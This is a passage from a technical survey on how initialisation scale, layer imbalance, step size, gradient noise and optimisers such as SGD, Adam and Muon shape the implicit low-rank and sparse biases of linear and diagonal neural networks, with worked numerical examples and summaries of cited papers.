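In the two-factor case, gradient descent from a tiny initialisation provably recovers the matrix, so the training method is responsible for the recovery. The paper describes this as the first proven case in which Guess and Check does worse than gradient descent.

Depth has the opposite effect. With each random matrix added to a product, the largest singular value tends to grow relative to the others. If every factor stretched one direction twice as much as another, ten factors would stretch it about a thousand times as much. A deep random product is therefore almost always close to rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one and the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property, a deep random product that fits the training data must be close to the true matrix. Alexander and colleagues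 proved that the probability of failure falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the depth.

They checked both results on 5×5 rank-one matrices with 15 measurements, taking the median of eight runs. In two-factor models, Guess and Check got worse as the width grew, eventually doing no better than blind drawing, while gradient descent from a small initialisation did well at every width. At a fixed width of five, Guess and Check improved as the depth rose to ten and approached gradient descent. The pattern was similar with tanh and Leaky ReLU, a piecewise linear activation, although gradient descent did less well with Leaky ReLU.

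The results for depth rest on narrow assumptions. The distribution rescales the weights so that their product always has norm one, the norm of the true matrix, whereas the theorem for width uses no such rescaling. More importantly, the theorem for depth covers only targets of rank one. A distribution concentrated near rank one is ideal for those targets, but it doesn't obviously help with targets of rank two or more. Gradient descent can add modes one at a time until it fits the data, so it doesn't depend on the true rank being one.

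## Large and uneven initialisation

Starting far from the origin removes the preference for low-rank and sparse solutions. When the weights are large, a tiny relative change in each can fit the data. In this lazy regime, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights hardly changes during training, so the model behaves like its linearisation at the start. In the rich regime, the weights change by far more than their starting size, and the gradient changes with them. The border between the regimes depends on α, the width of the network, the strength of the target and the relative sizes of the layers.

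### Why large weights barely move

Suppose a diagonal network has a single coefficient, β = w_+² − w_−², and both weights start at α, so its output starts at zero. If the input and target are both 1, gradient flow ends at the following values.

| α | Final w_+ | Final w_− | Tangent kernel at the start | Tangent kernel at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.05 | 4.95 | 200 | 200.04 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 8 | 8.9 |
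| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 4.0 |

The tangent kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of the model's outputs at x and x′ with respect to the weights. A small training step on x′ changes the prediction at x in proportion to K(x, x′). A model with a constant kernel trains exactly like a linear model. In the example, K(1, 1) = 4(w_+² + w_−²), which stays practically constant during training when α = 5 but grows fifty-fold when α = 0.1.

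The output of a network with L factors is a polynomial of degree L in the weights, so its gradient has degree L − 1. The kernel multiplies two gradients and therefore scales as α^(2(L−1)), as Woodworth and colleagues note. For plain regression, where L = 1, it does not depend on α. To change the output by a fixed amount, the weights must move a distance of about α^(−(L−1)), which is about α^(−L) relative to their size. With three factors, making the initial weights ten times larger therefore makes the relative change a thousand times smaller.

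Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned this reasoning into a criterion for any smooth model f. They compared two effects of a single gradient step: the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in Df, the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially while Df hardly changes. For squared error with targets y, this holds when

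κ = ‖f − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² is much less than 1,

where D²f is the second derivative and all terms take their starting values. In the example κ is 1/(4α²), which is 0.01 for α = 5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

For a product of L factors, κ falls as α^(−L), provided the starting output stays bounded. A model with a single weight, β = w², does not meet this condition. If w starts at 5, the output starts at 25 and the weight has to shrink to 1, so κ is 0.48, and it approaches 0.5 as the starting weight grows. Chizat and colleagues therefore set the starting output to zero, for example by pairing units of opposite sign, as with w_+ and w_− here.

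They then multiplied the output of such a model by a large constant c, which is equivalent to starting from larger weights. Over any fixed training time, the distance the weights move and the gap between the outputs of the model and its linearisation are both of order 1/c. If the linearised model can fit any outputs and the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some parabola), the model and its linearisation stay close throughout training and the loss falls exponentially. A model with too few weights to fit everything also converges exponentially when c is large, but it may end at a poor local minimum because its weights stay near their starting point.

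We can now see why lazy training has no low-rank bias. With two factors and G = ∇C(A), gradient flow gives

dA/dt = −(W_2 W_2^T G + G W_1^T W_1).

If the layers are wide and random, W_2 W_2^T and W_1^T W_1 both start close to the same multiple of the identity. In the lazy regime they stay close to it, so A moves along −G, as in plain regression. In matrix completion, G is zero at every unobserved entry, so those entries keep their random starting values.

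### Close to a saddle or close to a minimum

Jacot and colleagues distinguished the regimes by how far the starting point lies from the nearest global minimum and from the nearest saddle as the width k of the hidden layers grows. They drew all weights with variance k^(−γ) and required γ ≥ 1 − 1/L, because with a smaller γ the entries of the starting map grow without limit.

| Variance exponent γ | Distance to nearest global minimum | Distance to nearest saddle |
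|---|---|---|
| From 1 − 1/L up to 1 | k^(−(1−γ)(L−1)/2) | k^((1−γ)/2) |
| Exactly 1 | Order one | Order one |
| Above 1 | Order one | k^(−(γ−1)/2) |

If we ignore constants, a two-factor model of width 10,000 starts 0.1 from a global minimum and 10 from the nearest saddle when γ = 0.5. When γ = 2, it starts 0.01 from a saddle and 1 from the nearest minimum.

Setting the first and last factors to zero gives a saddle. These factors have on the order of k entries of size k^(−γ/2), so the initialisation is at a distance of order k^((1−γ)/2) from that saddle, and the theorem shows that the nearest saddle is at a distance of the same order. The distance to a minimum follows from the tangent kernel, which averages L k^((1−γ)(L−1)) at initialisation. Its square root is the typical size of the output's gradient, so changing the output by an amount of order one takes a distance of about one over that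 size. When γ exceeds 1, the gradient is too small for this calculation to hold, and the product has to grow from almost zero.

Jacot and colleagues tested the consequences on a 30×30 matrix of rank one, training the network on 20% of the entries and averaging over seven random starts. For γ below 1, the trained matrices had almost full rank, and the test error was about as large as that of predicting zero everywhere, or larger. For γ above 1, the test error approached zero, which requires a matrix close to the rank-one target. The transition became sharper as the width grew. The lazy runs could do worse than predicting zero because training leaves the unobserved entries at their random initial values, which have a variance of about one at γ = 1 − 1/L.

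The better solution takes longer to reach. Jacot and colleagues trained four-factor networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000. For γ below 1, the losses of the two wider networks fell exponentially, without plateaus. At γ = 1, the losses had plateaus of about the same length for widths 100 and 1,000. For γ above 1, wider networks had longer plateaus. In a wide random network, the size that matters is the length of a hidden unit's weight vector, which is about k^((1−γ)/2) at width k. The earlier calculation for a chain of weights then suggests that a four-factor network needs a time of order k^(γ−1) to escape. At γ = 2, a network ten times wider should take ten times longer to escape.

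### Width as a second control

Theorists first described the lazy regime for networks of infinite width, and Chizat and colleagues then showed that scale alone can produce it at any width. Woodworth and colleagues argued that width still matters because it is a more natural way to reach the lazy regime. A narrow network needs huge weights to be lazy, which make the signals inside it huge even if paired units cancel at the output, whereas a wide network can be lazy while all its weights and outputs are small.

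They studied the product UV^T, where U and V have k columns and independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation α. Each entry of the product is a sum of k terms with random signs, so its size is about α²√k. The diagonal entries of UU^T and VV^T are sums of k squares, which don't cancel, so their size is about α²k. These two matrices set the speed of training, as W_2 W_2^T and W_1^T W_1 do above. With a million columns and α = 0.01, the entries of the product start with size about 0.1, but UU^T and VV^T start close to 100 times the identity. This model is lazy for a target with strengths around 1.

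For commuting measurements, Woodworth and colleagues proved a precise version in the limit of infinite width, with a starting product that shrinks to zero. If training reaches an exact fit, that fit minimises the function Q_α of diagonal networks, applied to the singular values, with α²k/2 in place of α². It therefore has the least nuclear norm when α²k is small and the least Frobenius norm when α²k is large. The theorem does not cover matrix completion, but their experiments on it gave similar results. When α²k was well below one, training nearly minimised the nuclear norm and recovered the low-rank matrix. The lazy solution cannot recover that matrix until the number of known entries is proportional to the total number of entries.

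In the notation of Jacot and colleagues, α²k is k^(1−γ), so the two analyses place the border at the same point for two factors. Both are also consistent with Wendin and Altafini's observation that width alone does not force lazy training. An infinitely wide network is not lazy if its weights are small enough, and a narrow one can be lazy if it is suitably initialised.

### Lazy in some directions, rich in others

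A network need not be in one regime as a whole. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, found a single equation that covers both regimes for two factors with Gaussian starts. Let τ = α²k. If the width is large compared with the input and output dimensions, then with high probability

dA/dt ≈ −√(AA^T + τ²I) G − G √(A^T A + τ²I).

A singular value s of A therefore changes at a rate of about

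ds/dt = 2√(s² + τ²) g,

where g is the rate at which the cost falls as s grows. While s is much smaller than τ, the speed is 2τg, as in plain regression with a larger step size, so the direction is lazy. Once s is much larger than τ, the speed is 2sg, the equation for balanced layers, and larger singular values grow faster. Each direction can pass from lazy to rich when its own singular value crosses τ.

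For a fully observed target with modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, solving the equation from s = 0 gives the time each mode needs to reach half its strength.

| τ | Strength 4 | Strength 2 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 1.50 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

At τ = 0.01 the modes arrive one after another, and at τ = 10 they arrive together.

The term τ² also lets singular values cross zero, because the speed at s = 0 is 2τg. Under balanced flow they cannot cross, so a random start would lose half the modes on average. A wide random network always begins with s far below τ, because its singular values start at about α²√(kd) for a d×d map and k is much larger than d. During this lazy phase, the hidden directions turn towards the task. For a mode with input direction v and output direction u, the cosine of the angle between W_1 v and W_2^T u is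 about s/√(s² + τ²), so the two vectors are nearly perpendicular while s is far below τ and nearly parallel once s is far above it.

Tu and colleagues applied the equation to noisy data. The target is a d×d matrix of fixed rank whose singular values scale in proportion to d. The network is trained on a copy with independent Gaussian noise added to every entry, and the largest singular value of that noise scales only as √d. If τ scales faster than d, all directions stay lazy, signal and noise grow at the same relative speed, and the error on the clean matrix never approaches zero. If τ scales more slowly than d, the signal directions cross the threshold and finish growing before the noise grows. In a run with a target of rank five, the five largest singular values sped up as they crossed τ. The test error was lowest in a short window after these five had converged, so training has to stop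 then.

A smaller τ lowers the error at that point but lengthens training, the same trade-off that Jacot and colleagues found. Lazy training is also harder to reach than the infinite-width theory suggests. For this task, the width must exceed about d², or 10,000 hidden units for a 100×100 matrix, for τ to exceed d while the starting outputs stay bounded. Training becomes lazy at a much smaller τ if the target's largest singular value grows only as √d, as it does for a full-rank matrix with entries of order one.

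### Layers of unequal size

So far all layers started at similar sizes. In a diagonal network with separate weights, β_i = u_(+,i) v_(+,i) − u_(−,i) v_(−,i), the two layers can start at different ones. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, let both pairs start at the same values (u, v), and described the start by a scale p = |u||v| and a shape

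s = (|v| − |u|) / (|v| + |u|),

which is 0 for equal layers and approaches 1 or −1 as one layer dominates. They proved that gradient flow, if it fits the data, again minimises Q_α, but with α² replaced by

(u² + v²)/2 = p (1 + s²)/(1 − s²).

Since 1 + s² lies between 1 and 2, the ratio p/(1 − s²) determines the regime, so a tiny product p is not enough for a sparse solution. In the earlier example β_1 + 2β_2 = 2, with p = 0.0001, training from u = v = 0.01 ends at (0.010, 0.995), close to the sparse fit (0, 1). Training from u = 1 and v = 0.0001, which gives the same p, ends at (0.379, 0.811), close to the fit (0.4, 0.8) of least ℓ2 norm. Azulay and colleagues saw the same effect in a sparse regression with 100 examples and 1,000 coefficients, five of them non-zero. As s approached 1, the test error stayed high even for very small scales.

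In a fully connected network, it also matters which layer is larger. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a network with one hidden unit exactly. Its end-to-end map is β = a w, where w is the vector of incoming weights and a the outgoing weight, and δ = a² − ‖w‖² stays constant during training. Gradient flow gives

dβ/dt = −(a² I + w w^T) ∇C(β).

If a is much larger than w, the first term dominates, and β evolves as in plain linear regression while w turns quickly towards the target. This is lazy training. If w is much larger than a, the second term dominates, and β moves almost entirely along the direction in which w already points. The network quickly finds the best fit in that direction and then turns slowly, over a time proportional to |δ|. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime.

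For example, suppose the inputs are whitened, the target is (0, 1), w starts at (8, 6) and a starts close to zero, so δ is about −100. Within a few hundredths of a unit of time, β reaches (0.48, 0.36) and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.32. β then turns towards the target, taking about 220 units for the cosine between them to rise from 0.6 to 0.99.

If the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output, a large δ of either sign makes training lazy, so it does not matter which layer is larger. If the hidden layer is narrower than the input but not the output, a larger output layer gives lazy training and a larger input layer gives the delayed rich regime. In networks that widen from input to output, the reverse holds. Kunin and colleagues conclude that, in every case, a linear network learns features quickly only if its layers start balanced. Nonlinear networks behave differently.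 In the same paper's ReLU experiments, a small overall scale with a larger output layer gave the lowest test error, because the incoming weights change direction quickly and so change which inputs activate each unit.

The rich regime can still end at a solution that a fixed kernel would give. Azulay and colleagues proved that a fully connected two-factor network with a single output, in the limit of small initialisation, reaches the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, although its tangent kernel changes greatly during training. This is consistent with a low-rank bias, because a map with a single output always has rank one, and its nuclear norm equals its ℓ2 norm.

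Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the exact solutions to networks with many inputs and outputs. They assumed whitened inputs, a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of input and output, and a start with

W_2^T W_2 − W_1 W_1^T = λI.

If the weights also start aligned with the modes of the target, each singular value follows the equation of Tu and colleagues, with |λ|/2 in place of τ. At λ = 0 it follows a logistic curve. For large |λ| it grows towards its target in proportion to 1 − e^(−|λ|t), at the same relative speed for every mode. The table for τ = 10 therefore also describes λ = 20 or −20, and a large difference between layers has the same effect on the end-to-end map as a large overall scale.

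After training from an uneven initialisation, a mode of strength s has size √(s² + λ²/4) + λ/2 in W_2 W_2^T and √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 in W_1^T W_1. With λ = 20 and strengths 4, 2 and 1, the sizes in the large layer are 20.8, 20.2 and 20.0, so they are nearly equal. In the small layer they are 0.77, 0.20 and 0.05, so the small layer has learned the structure of the task even though the network as a whole trained lazily. When both layers start with large Gaussian weights, neither layer learns this structure.

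This hidden structure can be useful later. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, then taught them a new feature of one item. Networks with λ at zero or above extended the feature to related items, but those with a strongly negative λ did not. An unequal start also helps when the target changes sign. If a balanced network has learned M and must then learn −M, gradient flow leads it into a saddle, but a network with λ ≠ 0 always gets past the saddle. Balanced layers do better, however, when noise disturbs the weights after training. If the input and output dimensions are equal, the noise adds the least loss at λ = 0, where the weights are as small as the map allows.

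### One factor at zero

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, freezes a pretrained weight matrix, adds a product BA with a small inner dimension r, and trains only A and B. By default, A is initialised randomly and B to zero, so the model starts out identical to the pretrained one.

If G is the gradient of the cost with respect to the full matrix, the gradient for B is GA^T and the gradient for A is B^T G. When B = 0, the gradient for A is zero, but the gradient for B is not, unless every row of A is perpendicular to every row of G. For a random A and a non-zero G this has probability zero, so the start is not a critical point. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) writes out the simplest case, the model b a^T x with one example (x, y). The gradient for b is the error times a · x, which does not depend on b. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*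 (2024) points out that if A also starts at zero, both gradients vanish and no learning occurs.

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) notes that the start still lies close to the saddle whenever the random factor has a small scale. In the two-weight model with target 1, let u start at α and v at zero. Near the origin u grows as α cosh(t) and v as α sinh(t), so the product is ½α² sinh(2t). If this growth did not level off, the product would reach 1 after 0.7 units of time with α = 1 and after 5.3 with α = 0.01. The second time is slightly longer than the 4.6 needed when both weights start at 0.01. Setting only one factor to zero rules out an exact stall, but the size of the other factor decides how long the plateau lasts.

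At first, A receives almost no gradient while B receives a large one, which *ALLoRA* (2024) counts as a flaw of the method. The first step of size η sets BA to −ηGA^T A, which acts only on the part of an input that lies in the span of A's r rows. With r = 8 random rows and 1,000 input dimensions, that span captures on average 0.8% of the squared length of any given input direction. The rows of A have to turn before BA can use the rest, much as w has to turn in the network with one hidden unit when w starts far larger than a.

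Starting with A at zero and B random also leaves the pretrained model unchanged, but *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* shows that wide models train in fundamentally different ways under the two choices. Dominé and colleagues found that fine-tuning their two-factor networks worked better and converged faster when they first rescaled the layers to a larger λ, which makes the output-side factor larger than the input-side factor. The default LoRA start makes the input-side factor larger. But their networks, unlike LoRA, have no narrow hidden layer, so the result does not settle which LoRA factor should start at zero.

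## Step size, gradient noise and other optimisers

Most results so far assume gradient flow on all the data. In practice, training takes finite steps on small batches, often with weight decay or an optimiser that rescales the gradient. Finite steps and batch noise usually do not change the order of learning, and they change the final solution mainly when the data allow several exact fits. Optimisers that equalise the gradient's singular values, such as Muon, remove this order.

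### Finite steps on the full data

Near the origin of a two-factor model, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weights of a mode of strength s by 1 + ηs. This is less than the e^(ηs) of gradient flow, so growth is a little slower, especially for strong modes. With η = 0.1 and weights that start at 0.001, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 escape after 2.1, 3.8 and 7.2 units of time, compared with 1.7, 3.5 and 6.9 under gradient flow. Stronger modes still escape first because 1 + ηs increases with s.

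The theorem of Gidel and colleagues ties the step size to the gap between modes, and for modes of strength 4 and 3.9 it requires η to be below about 0.003. The proof needs this condition to keep its exponential bounds on the growth of each mode from overlapping, so larger steps need not reverse the order in which the modes are learned. Whatever the gap, gradient descent can't settle at a point where η times the curvature exceeds 2. A fitted mode of strength s has curvature of at least 2s, so η must be below 1/s_1, or 0.25 if the strongest mode has strength 4.

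This limit can decide between exact fits whose curvatures differ. Take the earlier diagonal network with the single equation β_1 + 2β_2 = 2, half the squared error as the loss, and a small start. The curvature at an exact fit is then about 4(|β_1| + 4|β_2|), which is 16 at the sparse fit (0, 1) and 8 at (2, 0). Gradient descent can settle at (0, 1) only if η is below 0.125. With η = 0.15, it can settle only where β_2 is at most 0.67.

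From a large start, the same limit can push training out of the lazy regime. The curvature for one example is 4 Σ x_i²(w_(+,i)² + w_(−,i)²), and the sum of the two squared weights is at least |β_i|. If all weights start at 5, the curvature in this example is 1,000, so the lazy solution is stable only for steps below 0.002. With a larger step, the weights have to shrink before training can converge. *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) proves that any stable solution has a bounded weighted ℓ1 norm, so large steps can produce sparse solutions where gradient flow would stay lazy. The result assumes inputs whose average isn't zero, presumably because the squared averages of the inputs can serve as the weights in the bound when there are several examples.

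### How finite steps shrink the effective α

For a diagonal network, one calculation covers both step size and noise. If g_i is the gradient with respect to β_i, a step multiplies w_(+,i) by 1 − 2ηg_i and w_(−,i) by 1 + 2ηg_i. Their product is therefore multiplied by

1 − 4η²g_i².

Gradient flow keeps this product at α², the value that appears in Q_α. Finite steps of size η reduce it. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* proves that if training reaches an exact fit, the fit still minimises Q_α up to a small correction, but with a separate α_i² for each coefficient, equal to α² multiplied by the factors |1 − 4η²g_i²| from all steps. The theorem holds for any batch size and any schedule of step sizes. For random Gaussian inputs and small enough steps, the total shrinkage is proportional to η divided by the batch size, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

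Shrinking α favours sparse solutions if it shrinks equally for all coefficients. Uneven shrinkage has the same effect as unequal starting weights, and penalises the coefficients with the smallest α_i most. Suppose there are 20 examples, each with 30 independent Gaussian inputs, and the true model has three coefficients equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero. The table gives the average squared gradient at the first step.

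| Data used for the step | Coefficients that should be 1 | Coefficients that should be 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 examples | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| One random example | 5 | 3 |

Full-batch gradient descent shrinks α_i mainly for the three coefficients that should grow, and so penalises the correct ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few random examples per step, shrinks every α_i by a similar amount. In experiments of this size with α = 0.1, larger steps lowered the test error of SGD and raised that of full-batch gradient descent. The difference was extreme just below the step size at which training diverges. There, the correct coefficients oscillated under full-batch gradient descent, and each oscillation shrank their α_i further and moved the coefficients towards zero. The formula for α_i is proved, but the claim that the first few steps largely fix how α_i varies across coefficients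 rests on observation.

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) describes a schedule that exploits this effect. With a large step, the loss falls and then hovers above zero while the coefficients that should be zero shrink exponentially. Reducing the step size afterwards lets SGD recover the sparse solution.

### Mini-batch noise when many fits exist

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied a continuous model of SGD. Each weight receives random kicks proportional to its own size and to the square root of the loss, so the noise disappears at an exact fit. They proved that, with high probability and for small enough η, training ends at the exact fit that gradient flow would reach if its weights had started at

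α_i = α exp(−2η h_i ∫ L dt).

Here h_i is the mean square of input i, L is a quarter of the mean squared error, and the integral is the area under the loss curve. If h_i = 1, η = 0.05 and the area is 20, α falls by a factor of e², for example from 0.05 to 0.007. Slower training gives a larger area and therefore a stronger preference for sparse solutions.

In their test with 40 examples, 100 inputs and five non-zero coefficients, SGD reached a lower validation error than gradient descent from each starting scale they tried. This advantage depends on the true model being sparse.

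### Mini-batch noise when only one map fits

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, looked at fully connected networks. They drew new whitened inputs for every batch and took the outputs from a fixed target matrix. Assuming balanced layers that are aligned with the target, they derived a separate random equation for each mode. If the mode has strength s and current size σ, the variance of its noise per unit of time is

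(η/b) L² (2(s − σ)² + q²) σ^(4(L−1)/L),

where b is the batch size, L the depth and q the standard deviation of any noise in the labels. Without label noise, this variance is zero at σ = 0 and at σ = s. It peaks at σ = s/2 for two factors and at 0.6s for four, so the noise along a mode is largest while the network is still learning it. With label noise, a peak exists only if q is small enough, which for two factors means at most s/2.

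In their simulations, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, from strongest to weakest, but took longer to learn each one, even without exact balance or alignment. At least part of the delay arises because gradient noise lowers the average logarithm of the growth factor. Take two equal weights, a target of strength 1, one Gaussian input x per step and η = 0.1. While the weights are small, each step multiplies them by about 1 + 0.1x². The average logarithm of this factor is 0.088, compared with 0.095 when x² is replaced by its average of 1. Starting from 0.001, the weights therefore typically need about 78 steps to reach order one instead of 72.

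Without label noise, every mode ends exactly at its target strength s, as under gradient flow. With label noise, each mode's size keeps fluctuating around a value close to s, with a variance of about ηq²s/b for two factors.

Pesme and colleagues found that gradient noise changes the solution when there are fewer examples than coefficients. Infinitely many maps then fit the data exactly, and noise leads training to a different one by reducing the effective α. Corlouer and colleagues found that noise doesn't change the solution when training uses a stream of fresh examples. The stream determines the whole map, so noise can only affect how long training takes to reach it.

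### Label noise

Noisy labels keep the gradient noisy even at an exact fit. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a two-factor network with one output and m hidden units, adding a random error of +q or −q to the label at every step. They started the network in the lazy regime, with incoming weight vectors w_i of length about 1 and outgoing weights a_i of size about 1/√m.

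Gradient flow conserves the difference ‖w_i‖² − a_i². A finite step changes it by

η²e²(a_i²‖x‖² − (w_i · x)²),

where e is the prediction error on the noisy label. In a very wide network a_i is tiny, so the change is usually negative and w_i shrinks. Once the network fits the clean data, e is still about q, and ‖w_i‖² falls by a fraction of roughly η²q² per step. With η = 0.01 and q = 1, it takes about 10,000 steps to fall by a factor of e.

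Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every hidden unit leaves the lazy regime. In a network of width 10,000, a unit counts as having left once it has moved by only 1% of its starting length. In a second phase, the units turn towards the true solution. The researchers extended the analysis to sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding flat regions of the loss, and found the same transition. They also trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and randomly changed 5–20% of the labels at each step. This raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, and the networks kept more of their accuracy after pruning.

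### Jumps to lower rank

Weight decay combined with SGD noise can lower the rank of a solution already found in training. With three or more factors, the loss with weight decay has local minima of different ranks, including one at the origin, and gradient descent can get stuck at a minimum whose rank is too high. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, proved that for matrix completion, if the weight decay λ and the step size are small enough, SGD can jump from such a minimum to one of lower rank but can't jump back.

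The jumps happen by chance, because SGD picks one known entry at random for each step. If every pick for a long time falls in the same r columns of the matrix, the weights that serve only the other columns receive no gradient from the data, and weight decay shrinks them almost to zero. The rank is then about r or lower. The lost modes can't return, for the same reason that weight decay makes the origin a trap when there are three or more factors.

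Wang and Jacot show that the chance of such a run of picks is at least (r/d)^T for a d×d matrix, where T is of order 1/(λη). For a 10×10 matrix with r = 5 and λ = η = 0.1, this bound is about 10^(−30), and they warn that the average wait can be absurdly long. The theorem also implies that SGD eventually reaches rank one or lower, whatever rank the data require, so training has to stop at the right moment. It assumes that each pick is independent, but in practice training usually goes through a shuffled dataset, which may rule out long runs.

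They did observe jumps in 2×2 problems, using much larger steps. A three-factor network with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2 dropped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Runs that branched off before the jump, with a smaller λ and η, failed to recover the missing entry, while runs that branched off afterwards recovered it. In a harder version, none of the five three-factor networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-factor networks did.

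### Muon and Adam

Muon is an optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its language model DeepSeek-V4. For each weight matrix, it computes a running average of the gradients and changes all non-zero singular values of this average to approximately 1. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version without a running average, spectral gradient descent, which sets the non-zero singular values of the gradient itself to exactly 1.

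In a two-factor network whose small starting weights are aligned with the modes of the target, a mode of strength s has weight w in each factor. Gradient flow gives dw/dt = w(s − w²), but the spectral version gives dw/dt = 1 until w² reaches s. Under the spectral version, the learned strength σ = w² of every mode therefore grows as t² from a tiny start and stops at time √s. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result to Bhavya Vasudeva and co-authors. The table shows the stages for modes of strength 4, 2 and 1.

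| Stage | Gradient flow | Loss | Spectral gradient flow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Second | 4, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Third | 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 4, 2, 1 | 0 |

Unlike gradient flow, spectral gradient flow finishes the weakest mode first, and the map has full rank throughout. Its path avoids the saddles, so a smaller initialisation doesn't cause a long plateau. The same calculation for L factors gives a finishing time of s^(1/L), without the power-law delay of gradient flow. The method also takes equally long steps along real modes and along directions that contain only noise. Dragutinović and colleagues saw strong oscillations for this reason, although their linear networks still converged to the right map.

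The order of learning matters when several maps fit the data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input and seven output sources, each with its own layer, joined by a shared 64×64 matrix. The task was the same for every pair, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly. SGD also solved the unseen pairs and found a shared matrix of rank about four, the true dimension of the task. Spectral gradient descent did poorly on the unseen pairs, and its matrix had a much higher effective rank.

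Learning the strongest pattern first isn't always an advantage. In another experiment, a nonlinear image classifier could recognise digits either by their shape or by a single bright pixel that revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on shape for longer than Muon and reached higher accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better, because SGD learned the pixel first.

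Adam rescales each weight's step separately. If we ignore its running averages, every weight moves at the same speed in the direction that lowers the loss. For the diagonal model β_i = w_i², this is the same as spectral gradient descent. In the example β_1 + 2β_2 = 2, both coefficients then grow equally from a tiny start and end at (0.67, 0.67), whereas gradient descent ends near the sparse fit (0, 1). In fully connected networks, Adam rescales individual entries rather than modes, so the calculation no longer separates by mode. Ignoring the running averages also misses part of Adam's behaviour, since Achour and colleagues found that Adam can stay near non-strict saddles for many epochs.

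### How long the starting scale matters

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from 25 starting scales, with ten random seeds each, to measure how much the starting scale still affects a trained network. With a small step size of 0.001 and batches of 128, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels from every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Under the same conditions, the gap between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across scales was 4.3 percentage points for Adam and 4.0 for Muon.

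Running SGD for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed its spread. Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of time. For SGD, they propose the squared step size divided by the batch size, summed over all steps. This matches the theory for linear models, where α and the conserved quantities erode at second order in the step size. For a fixed number of epochs, larger batches also mean fewer steps, so the measure is proportional to (η/b)². The table gives it relative to its smallest value.

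| Step size | Batch size | Relative value of the measure | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

Runs with similar values have similar spreads, even though their step and batch sizes differ. Weight decay erases the effect of the starting scale faster, and its effect is measured separately, by the sum of the step sizes times λ. Adding a weight decay of 0.01 at a step size of 0.01 cut the spread to 0.3 points for both batch sizes. With a standard tuned recipe of large steps, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, the spread at batch size 128 was zero and test accuracy was 94.2%.

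## What carries over to nonlinear networks

The saddle at the origin and the slow first escape from it remain when we put a nonlinear activation between the layers, but the later stages of training carry over less reliably.

The ReLU activation outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In a ReLU network of L layers without bias terms (constants added inside the units), multiplying all weights by a positive α multiplies the output by α^L, as in a linear network. Close to the origin the loss is therefore still C(0) plus a term of degree L in the weights, so its slope at the origin is zero when L is at least two. Because of the kink in ReLU, this term is not a polynomial, but the earlier argument about how the direction of the weights settles depends only on its degree. Smooth activations such as tanh are almost linear near zero, so the leading term is the same as in a linear network, which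 is why the escape law of Rawal and DeWeese covers them.

Only part of the balance between layers carries over to ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Gradient flow therefore conserves, for each hidden unit, the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. These differences are the diagonal entries of the matrix that linear networks conserve. The off-diagonal entries can change, so the singular directions of neighbouring ReLU layers need not line up. With smooth activations, even the conservation for each unit is only approximate.

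### Which hidden units can leave a saddle

In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer and squared error. The loss has kinks, so they call a point stationary if no direction lowers the loss to first order.

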